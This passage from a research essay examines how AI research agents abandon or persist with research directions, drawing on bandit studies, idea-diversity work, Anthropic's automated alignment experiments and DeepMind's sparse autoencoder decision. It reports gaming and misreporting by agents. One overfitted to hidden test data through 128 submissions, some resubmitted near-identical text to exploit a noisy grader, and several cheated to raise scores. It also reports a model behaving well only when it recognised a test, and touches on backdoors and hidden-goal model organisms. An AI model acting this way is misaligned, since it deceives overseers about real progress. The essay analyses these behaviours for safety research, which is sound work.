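| Persists with a dead end | 20.2% | 21% | 11% | 27% |
| Finds a severe flaw but doesn't fix it | 82.5% | 82% | 84% | 87% |

These figures don't measure how often agents abandon good directions. Much of what Fei and colleagues count as premature termination is an agent abandoning the whole assignment. In one example, Qwen3.7 Max wrote down a hypothesis and then stopped after about a minute, apparently waiting for further instructions. It had not tested the hypothesis and had no reason to think it was bad.

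The misdiagnosed system faults are closer to what a pruning rule might get wrong. One agent, running on GLM-5.2, had to restore damaged images and started with strong models that other researchers had trained. The models ran extremely slowly, and the agent blamed the hardware, but the cause was its own cancelled jobs, which were still blocking the processor. The agent noted this in its log and wrote that the models might now work, but it used weaker ones and finished below the best published result.

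Opus 4.8 seldom quit, but it considered too narrow a range of hypotheses in a quarter of its runs. Across the full sample, agents persisted with dead ends more often than they quit. An agent that never seriously considers a second hypothesis has nothing to switch to, so it may appear persistent because it explores too little.

On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the AI judge found 81% of the failures the experts found, and was correct about 85% of the failures it reported. Fei and colleagues consider its labels less reliable for failures of reasoning, including quitting, narrow hypotheses and dead ends. They also can't rule out that limits on time and computing contributed to the quitting. Each model ran in only one kind of agent software, and only GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, so its high rate might come from the software or the model.

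### Language models as gamblers

Bandit problems offer a cleaner test because the experimenter knows which arm is best and can directly measure how often a model abandons it. A standard measure is the suffix failure, which *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) credits to Krishnamurthy and colleagues. A run has a suffix failure at a given time if the model never chooses the best arm from then on.

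One unlucky result can make a simple strategy abandon the better option permanently. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, and a gambler tries each once and then always plays the one with the higher average payout. There is a 16% chance that, on those first tries, the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays out. The better machine's average is then zero and the other's will always stay above zero, so the gambler will never play the better machine again.

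Small language models often behave a bit like this gambler. In *TextBandit* (2025), four models played a bandit problem described in words. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89% of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B chose it only 38% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 32% and Phi-2 25%. The models tended to pick an arm at random and then keep choosing it, even if it didn't have the best success rate. The experimenters had suppressed step-by-step reasoning to get short answers, so the models might have done better otherwise.

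*Failing to Explore* (2026) found the same problem in richer tasks. In one, a model had a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. Models often committed early to a nearby peak and spent most of their remaining queries around it. On every task and at every query limit, simple programs that explored first and exploited later did better than the models.

Training might reduce a model's tendency to give up on options too early. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models on bandit problems with five arms and 50 pulls. Some versions learned from worked examples of UCB, a standard strategy, and others by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good choices or for matching UCB's choices. Like AIRA's rule for choosing branches, UCB adds a bonus to the average score of any arm that has had few tries.

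The trained models earned about as much as standard bandit strategies, even when the game was six times longer than in training. However, they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Some of those trained to imitate UCB earned more than UCB by giving up on an arm sooner after poor results. Training had rewarded higher average earnings, which a rare large loss reduces only slightly.

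UCB can also abandon an arm too early. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an arm has been tried once and scored −0.249, while the leading arm has averaged 1.015 over seven tries. With the bonus size they used, if the leader keeps averaging about 1, UCB would not return to the other arm for more than 500 pulls, longer than any of their games. Single results in these games vary by about 1 point around an arm's true average. An arm with a true average of 1.2, better than the leader's, would score that low or lower on its first try about 7% of the time.

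Real research ideas also come with descriptions, which can influence a model before it has any results. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave arms names that were either helpful or misleading. In a plain bandit problem with five misleadingly named arms, Qwen3-32B had tried an average of only 1.1 arms by the ninth turn. Its regret was 0.97, on a scale where 1 means always playing the worst arm. With helpful names it tried just as few arms, but its regret was only 0.06. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried more arms and had lower regret, though misleading names hurt it too.

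Most of these models are small, and pulling a bandit arm takes no skill, so we can't infer from these results how often a leading research agent makes the same mistake. But they show that a model can raise its average score by learning to give up faster. A company that trained research agents only on short tasks could encourage this without noticing.

### Ideas that never get a trial

A search can also lose an idea by never proposing it. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas from five language models, each used with five methods of generating ideas. The models received five related papers from one of 155 research areas and had to propose something new. Most of the systems could also search for more papers.

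To measure breadth, Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average distance between ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were about 7.5% closer together. They were less spread out than the human papers in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Combining different models raised the average distance to 0.570, still below the human figure.

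About 90% of the AI ideas included a method that didn't appear in the five starting papers, but only 10.5% included a question that didn't appear there. The AI ideas were also closer to the starting papers than later human work was, with an average distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410.

This last comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They received all five starting papers at once, and Tang and Yang measured the distance from the average of the five. A human paper counted as later work if it cited just one of them, so it could more easily be about something else. Four of the five models were also fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 study of agents that generate ideas together, similarly found that stronger models produced better individual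 ideas but added less and less variety.

Tang and Yang also estimated that AI ideas would have less impact than later human work, because human papers similar to the AI ideas received fewer citations. This evidence is much weaker, because when they tested the method on human papers, a paper's citation count had a correlation of only 0.155 with those of similar papers. By this measure, GPT-5.4's ideas were about as promising as later human work, despite their narrow range.

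*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues at Meta, 2025) studied idea diversity, meaning how widely an agent's first proposals varied in the kinds of model they would use. Across 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions, agents with more varied proposals tended to do better.

That could just mean that better agents also have more varied ideas. According to a summary of *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, the team therefore changed the instructions so that the same agents would propose less varied ideas, and the agents' results got worse. Variety helps partly because an agent that can't get one kind of model to run may still succeed with another. A narrow search is therefore especially vulnerable to implementation faults that make a good direction look bad.

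### Predicting which ideas will work

If a model could predict which ideas will succeed, an agent could safely skip the rest. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gives a model descriptions of two ideas and asks which will score better on a set of benchmarks. It also tests the model on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had recently implemented, so the model could not have read the results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for the same purpose on 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

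A predictor that is useful for deciding what to try first can still be dangerous as a filter. Suppose it picks the better of two ideas 65% of the time, and an agent uses it to run a knockout tournament among 16 ideas. The best idea has to win four rounds, which happens only about 18% of the time. That is nearly three times better than picking at random, but the agent would still usually discard the best idea without testing it.

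Leaderboards are also biased training data. They mostly record the final scores of ideas that someone finished and published. A model trained on them gets few examples of ideas that failed completely, and no information about how long the successful ones looked hopeless.

Some researchers test whether models can predict an idea's popularity instead of its success. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 52 topics. Li and colleagues gave models the literature on each topic up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas, and checked whether later papers pursued them. Two older Qwen models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, which are presumably easier to match. Li and colleagues could not establish how much of the advantage came from breadth.

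Even an accurate forecast of an idea's popularity would be a poor guide to whether to prune it. In the early 1990s, a good forecaster would have predicted that few researchers would work on messenger RNA as a medicine. An agent that ranked ideas by such forecasts would have given up on it.

### When every attempt gets a score

Agents look much more persistent when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases of agents beating human baselines on such problems, including speeding up the training of a small language model and training strong models under weaker supervision. The agent can see from the score whether its last change helped, so it always has an obvious next step. On an open-ended question, the agent must also decide whether a poor result was caused by the idea, the data or the test.

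An agent may stop before its time runs out even when it has a score to improve. On PostTrainBench, which asks agents to improve small language models within a fixed period, Kirgis and colleagues note that the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Agents can also persist uselessly. One agent studied by Fei and colleagues, which had to detect attacks on computer networks, sent 128 sets of answers to the scoring service and kept whichever cut-off scored best on the hidden test data, which improved its score without improving its method.

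Another agent in that study gave up too early on part of a problem, even though it had exact scores for every part. It had to estimate physical quantities in six sets of simulations, and its overall result was the average of the six scores. After four attempts it was doing well on four of the sets, but it scored −12.1 on the one about fluid flowing through porous material. This was by far its worst score, although earlier attempts had raised it from −56.5.

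The agent correctly identified this part as the main problem. After one more failed attempt, it decided that the data were too limited for further progress. It then worked on a part where it was already ahead and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the overall average by 0.07. Raising the problem part's score halfway from −12.1 to zero would have improved the average by about 1.

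## What happened when AI agents ran alignment research?

Anthropic has run two large experiments in which AI agents did alignment research and received a score for every attempt. The agents beat the human baselines in both. But the results seem to conflict on whether it matters when agents working in parallel abandon most directions and concentrate on a few.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment, by Wen and colleagues, studied how to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the strong student had four billion. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chatbot replies it predicted people would prefer, and the student had to learn from these unreliable labels.

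Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and their computing and model use cost about $18,000. For example, if the teacher were 60% accurate and a student trained on correct labels were 80% accurate, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

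The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, so the 0.97 partly reflects tuning to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, gives results on two tasks the agents hadn't used in their search. The best idea scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That idea relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. A team that had tested it only on code would have had good reason to drop it.

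Agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores in all the experiments described here, which is another reason to test their ideas on new data.

### Nine agents, few directions

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internals. The other team got no suggestions, and its agents soon converged on a few directions, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, this team reached almost three times the human baseline, so it finished below 0.69.

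To track the crowding, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each step:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If seven work on self-training and the other two each have a family to themselves, it is 0.99 bits, and if all nine work in one family, it is zero. The entropy fell quickly in the team without suggestions, while the other team stayed spread out.

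No rule required the agents to abandon any direction. Copying a promising result from the shared forum is usually a sensible choice for one agent, but the team ended up with hardly any agents working on most of the directions. Kitcher's chemists would likewise neglect the other theories if they all followed the evidence to the same one.

This comparison involved only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. But Wen and colleagues saw similar crowding during development, when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. The agents also did much worse when given these ideas. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to one kept going after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have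 changed course. Dropping specific ideas quickly therefore seems to have helped the agents, even though dropping whole directions seems to have hurt them.

### Directions that people expected to fail

Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, but they don't say how many or which ones, so we can't work out how often the researchers' forecasts were wrong. The five successful ideas they describe in detail are quite varied.

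| Idea | What it does with the weak teacher's labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | Looks inside the student for a signal of which reply is better, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it | 0.93 |
| Label correction | Estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusts it | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
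| Two-stage training | Starts with the labels the teacher is surest of, then adds the rest | 0.68 |
| Learnability | Softens the labels on examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

Even the weakest of the five ideas scored 2.7 times the human baseline. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuitive sense of which ideas will work, and could lead to successes in directions a researcher would have given up on. The five ideas are some evidence for this, but the researchers picked them because they were interesting, and a full list would include many failures.

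People still supplied the starting suggestions that kept the better team exploring different research directions. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) called proposing research directions the only meaningful part a human played in the work.

### Ideas that fail on small models

In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed, as did ideas based on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its instructions. They attribute these failures to the small models' limited abilities and think both directions might work on more capable models.

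Reinforcement learning stalls, as it did on the programming puzzles, when a model never succeeds. Suppose a small model writes a useful critique of an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a larger one does so once in 20. With 16 attempts per question, the small model would have a success to learn from on 1.6% of questions, and the larger model on 56%. The same research direction would look hopeless when tested on the small model and promising on the larger one.

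An idea that depends on a large model's abilities may fail on a small one, so a record of failures on small models is a poor reason to prune a direction for large ones. Researchers will collect many such records because they search on small models, where each training run takes under two hours.

Success on small models didn't carry over reliably either. Wen and colleagues tried the label-correction idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The idea uses the strong model's preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they had it answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

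That explanation is plausible and testable. If it is right, letting the model reason before it answers should produce a gain. Until someone tests this, the result is also consistent with the idea not working at that scale. The result provides very little evidence about the agents' other ideas, several of which had scored higher but were not tested in production. Anthropic does conclude more generally that the agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and data they are given.

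### Ten alignment failures and an undefined plateau

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the second experiment, which covered ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small model of two to seven billion parameters, starting from a shared literature survey written by other agents. Each method the five agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, followed by three to five tests.

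The agents proposed 1,601 methods for ten problems. The top-scoring method for each problem closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. In all ten cases, that method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents never saw.

The overall score was the geometric mean of the gains on the separate tests, so a method that left any test unimproved scored zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score lower than one that closed 10% on all three. This discourages narrow fixes, but a pruning rule that used only the overall score could drop a direction that would be the best after one repair. The agents could avoid this mistake because they also received the result of each test.

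Twenty-eight human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. Unlike the agents, they couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks for damage to the model's general abilities. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct comparison, since the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

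Each agent worked until it had used 48 hours or its performance had plateaued. Chen and colleagues don't define a plateau in the main text or the appendices. They don't say how long an agent could go without progress or what size of gain counted as progress, so readers can't check whether the rule stopped any agent too early. They do list deciding when to stop an experiment early as something future work should improve. The reward-hacking run tested only 44 methods, compared with at least 151 for every other problem, but it had already closed 96% of the gap and probably had little left to gain.

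Two longer runs show how much the definition could matter. In these runs, twelve agents worked for seven days on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once, first with a 32-billion-parameter model and then with a 72-billion-parameter one. The table gives the best valid score so far.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 1 day | After 3 days | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
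| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

A rule that ended any run gaining less than two points in two days would have stopped the 32-billion run on the third day and lost the 3.4 points that came later. The same rule would have been right for the 72-billion run, where the last improvement came 80 hours before the end and none of the 112 later submissions did better. Stopping 48 hours after that improvement would have saved 32 hours of work by twelve agents with eight processors each, or 3,072 processor-hours.

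Even when scores levelled off at the end of a run, the model may still have had room to become safer. In the 32-billion run, one submission scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's score, but it failed the researchers' checks because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues note that another method may achieve the same gains with fewer refusals.

On the other hand, late gains in the score may be worth less than they seem. Chen and colleagues tested four methods of different rank from the deception run with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses from 1 (safest) to 10. The lowest-ranked method scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the winner 5.7, with no real difference between the last two. If that pattern is common, an agent that stopped halfway up the leaderboard would have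 lost little real improvement. But they tested this on only two problems and present it as an open question.

### Following the literature

For each problem, the agents mostly converged on one way of training. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic observes that the agents mostly chose methods the research literature favours and then refined them.

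The agents could still change approach. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began mainly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run because it worked better.

How narrow a search looks depends on how finely the ideas are sorted. One approach dominated every problem when the ideas were sorted by training method. Chen and colleagues also sorted them into seven to ten families for each problem, based on the literature, and by that measure the agents kept exploring to the end on hallucination, privacy violation and reward hacking. Whether a rule meant to protect neglected directions takes effect on a given run could therefore depend on the list of families it uses.

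Another of their experiments shows how much settling on the wrong family of methods can limit results. They repeated the sycophancy search with some kinds of training forbidden. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap with any training data and 6.0% with public data only. When the agents could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to possible answers, they reached 18.7%. With no restrictions, they reached 26.4%. The agents proposed more methods in the run that ended at 4.5% than in any other.

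A search that had dropped self-distillation early would probably have levelled off at about a quarter of what was possible, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Each condition was run only once, but the gap between 4.5% and 26.4% is large. The agents avoided this problem when they were free to choose, probably because they had already found a good family of methods in the literature. The same reliance on the literature could do a lot of harm on a problem where most published work is wrong, as it was for stomach ulcers in the 1960s.

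### Would more variety have helped?

Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored didn't correlate with their scores. During the runs, idea diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while the best score so far kept rising. This is weak evidence, because a best-so-far score can never fall and will rise whether or not diversity helps. A better test would compare runs that stayed varied with runs that didn't.

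They also found that the runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, and call this exploratory phase the productive part of a run. But any search tends to make most of its gains early, even when later attempts don't build on earlier ones. Among 160 random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of the first 40 would on average be about 98% as high as the highest of all 160.

Their experiments with human ideas are more informative. They gave each of 30 new runs one human idea and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. They told the agents to implement the human idea faithfully, improve it, and switch to another mechanism only if the alternative clearly did better after the human idea had been given a fair trial. The two groups ended with similar scores.

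Human ideas may have made little difference because the agents would have found similar ones anyway. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. Both groups also read the same literature. Chen and colleagues therefore say the comparison tests only whether it helps to have a person choose the starting point, not whether human ideas help.

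They also compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. Some teams had no human idea, some had one idea shared by all five agents, and some had a different idea for each agent. Neither kind of guidance helped, and the teams without any finished slightly ahead. The teams with five ideas started out more varied, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family.

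This result seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that agents did much better with different starting directions, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An open problem on which existing methods did poorly | Well-studied failures with published remedies |
| Agents in a team | Nine, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, on Claude Opus 4.8 |
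| Shared literature survey | No | Yes |
| Starting directions | Vague suggestions | Detailed proposals |
| Variety after the start | Lasted | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Teams of each kind | One | Seven, on jailbreaks |

The difference in how long the variety lasted may resolve the contradiction. In the first experiment, the agents kept working on different ideas and did better. In the second, they abandoned their assigned ideas so quickly that the experiment hardly tested lasting variety. It does show that different starting points don't guarantee that variety will last, which is a warning for anyone who wants to use them as a safeguard.

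The literature survey probably mattered too. If a survey identifies a good family of methods, spreading agents out mostly sends them to worse ones. On an open problem, nobody knows which family is good, so variety is more useful. The newer model might also need less help. To separate these explanations, someone could repeat the first experiment with a literature survey, or repeat the second while keeping each agent on its own direction for longer.

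In one experiment, Chen and colleagues forced the agents away from obvious ideas throughout a run by having a judging model reject any proposal it didn't rate as sufficiently surprising. The best score after a similar number of attempts rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. The pattern reversed in the Petri audit, where the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

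Each problem was run only once, and repeated sycophancy runs under the same conditions varied a lot, so the rise to 34% could be luck. The result still suggests that the filter did little harm. If the agents had already been working on the only good ideas, forbidding the obvious ones should have lowered their scores.

Cutting communication didn't help the agents, although it does in Zollman's model when learning is hard. When the researchers removed the forum from a sycophancy run, so that the agents couldn't see one another's results, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This was a single run, so the drop could be noise.

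### Runs that repeat each other

Three case studies at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact give some reason to doubt that rerunning a whole search would recover the directions it dropped. In each, a group of four to six Claude agents shared a task and a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings. When the researchers repeated two of the runs, the agents did much the same things.

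In one of the repeated runs, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) in a model and make it survive further training. The scoring test was too easy, so scores reached the maximum almost at once. A rule that ends runs when scores plateau would have stopped this one there. Instead, the agents built harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three cases. In the rerun, with one agent fewer, the agents again decided the test was too easy, built harder ones and tried equivalent strategies.

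The other repeated task was to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting opinions from Claude and present it in a blog post, which a language model graded. The agents soon noticed that the grades were noisy and began resubmitting nearly the same text, hoping for a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers then repeated the task with a different Claude model, a different number of agents and more time, and saw the same behaviour. Both groups of agents chose the same main piece of evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a particular software package, although nobody had suggested it.

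Two reruns are a small sample, but they matter to anyone who repeats runs to catch mistakes. Suppose a run has a 50% chance of overlooking a good direction. If runs are independent, the chance that four runs all overlook it is only 6%. If every run makes the same choices, the chance stays at 50%, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the direction was worthless.

The third case, in which agents taught a model artificial groups of concepts, had no reported rerun. Its scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had ended its own experiment to copy a competitor, which no one could have seen from the leaderboard.

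People can also abandon a run too early. The researcher in charge of the blog-post task had dismissed the rerun entirely, but questioning the agents partway through revealed some real research. One agent had restarted with no memory of the contest over scores and begun collecting and analysing posts from an alignment research forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

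## Which alignment directions could a plateau rule wrongly drop?

Anthropic's agents got a score for every method they tried, which is unusual in alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which also reports on the ten-problem experiment, warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Plateau rules may favour some kinds of alignment research over others. The argument is that a plateau rule needs a score, and some alignment directions are harder to score than others, so resources will drift towards the directions that are easy to score, regardless of their worth. The two premises hold up fairly well, but the conclusion needs some extra assumptions.

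### From scores to drift

Anyone can score a research direction, for instance by asking a language model to grade its reports. A plateau rule can then be applied, but flat scores may only mean that the grader can't recognise progress. The rule can't drop a direction that has no score, but that direction could still lose funding because its researchers have no measured gains to show when someone divides up the budget.

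*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why good scores are scarce in alignment. It calls a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if they may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't write down a rule for it. In a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't correct it.

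One such task is deciding whether good results on today's honesty tests mean that a more advanced model will be honest. Nobody can safely test this by giving a possibly misaligned AI the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures.

Bowkis and colleagues list choosing between research directions as another hard-to-supervise task, so replacing a plateau rule with a human reviewer doesn't remove the difficulty. They give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. Later experiments and theory corrected that mistake, but in alignment a wrong safety judgement could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. An untrustworthy AI researcher could also bias decisions about which directions to drop.

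In a toy example of this drift, two directions each start with half of a budget, and every month any direction without a measurable gain loses a fifth of its share to the other. If researchers can measure progress on only one of them, and it keeps improving, the other will have 13% of the budget after six months and 3% after a year, regardless of how valuable either direction is.

But the drift happens only if the directions compete for the same budget and nobody protects the one without a score. Some drift may be right, since researchers who get quick feedback tend to make faster progress. People also have a bias the opposite way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) expect too many researchers to choose curiosity-driven basic science because it appeals to them. An agent that learned to do research by raising scores may have no such bias to offset the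 drift.

### Three kinds of alignment work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the field into three, which helps show where a plateau would be informative. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what alignment is. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual, although it is often the hardest part of an empirical project.

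Plateau rules suit empirical research best. If a benchmark score stays flat after many varied attempts, the approach may well have run out, but the test may instead have stopped working. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. A plateau rule would have ended work on those tests, since the score had no room to improve. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers suppressed its internal signal for being in a test, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The suppression itself might have caused some of that behaviour, though Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely.

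Cotton-Barratt points out that conceptual research has no verifiable signal of progress. Suppose a researcher spends six months on what it would mean for an AI to be honest about things its users can't check. A plateau might be six months without a paper, or six months of papers that all get the same grade from a reviewer. Either could happen whether the research is at a dead end or progressing slowly.

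Rising grades would not be much better evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents for human approval concentrates their errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. There are sometimes good reasons to stop conceptual work, such as a proof that an approach can't succeed, but those reasons hold whether or not there is a plateau.

Dropping conceptual work can also damage the other two kinds, because they use measures that conceptual work supplies. A plateau rule would tend to cut this work, even though it could have corrected the score the rule uses. Cotton-Barratt expects that agents may automate a lot of empirical research before they can do conceptual research well, which would make it more important to specify what they should measure.

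In direct alignment work, a plateau can mean success or failure. Suppose an agent auditing training data finds 40 faulty examples in the first week, five in the second and none in the third. The data may be nearly clean, or the agent may be unable to recognise the faults that remain. Researchers could test this by planting 20 known faults in the data. If the agent catches 19, finding nothing in the third week is reassuring, but if it catches only four, the plateau mostly reflects the agent's limits. Even if the data is nearly clean, the plateau justifies stopping only for that dataset, because the next model will have new training data.

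### Failures without a benchmark

Some failures are too rare to affect a score. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A benchmark of 1,000 conversations will show no failures 99% of the time, so even a perfect fix would usually leave the score unchanged. Researchers would need about 2.3 million conversations with each version of the model to have an even chance of detecting a fix that halved the failure rate.

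Other failures could not be measured until recently. Nanda and colleagues note that researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently in tests, but had seen only minor examples before 2025. A research direction on this problem in 2020 would have had nothing to measure for years, and would then have become urgent within months. When no good test exists, Nanda and colleagues usually recommend waiting until models advance. That is sensible advice for people, who can remember why they stopped, but an automated search may record only that the direction made no progress.

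Researchers can partly solve this problem by training a model to have a failure they want to study. They call the result a model organism, after species such as fruit flies that biologists study because they are convenient. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes these models as settings where researchers can measure success and failure.

A plateau on a model organism may reflect how researchers built the organism. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to find it. The investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents gave the goal away, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this would work on a real case. An agent could score perfectly on such a test, and a plateau rule could end the direction as solved, even though no one had learned how to find a hidden goal that arose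 naturally.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry, called a latent, would correspond to a concept the model uses.

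Researchers usually scored an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed the activations with a given number of latents. The team spent much of 2024 on this research, and new designs improved the score, so a plateau rule based on that score might well have kept the direction going. But Nanda and colleagues later wrote that they couldn't tell what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant for anything they wanted to do.

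Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose the task of detecting harmful requests, which people would care about even if they had no interest in autoencoders. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, using the activations of Google's Gemma 2 model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that the detectors hadn't seen.

Some detectors used only a few latents, while others were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of all the activations. The team expected the latent-based detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

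Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder also appeared to lose relevant information. A linear probe that used its reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts than one that used the original activations, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

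The latents did help the team notice that the harmless examples in its data included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Fixing this fault probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified changing direction. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders rarely improved on simple detectors, and other groups had reported poor results when using them to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, good uses for them should have been easier to find.

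Several failures deserve more weight than one. Suppose a useful technique would fail such a test 60% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time. Starting from even odds, one failure lowers the chance that the technique is useful to 39%, and four independent failures lower it to 14%. These failures weren't fully independent, though. The studies used autoencoders of roughly the same generation, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

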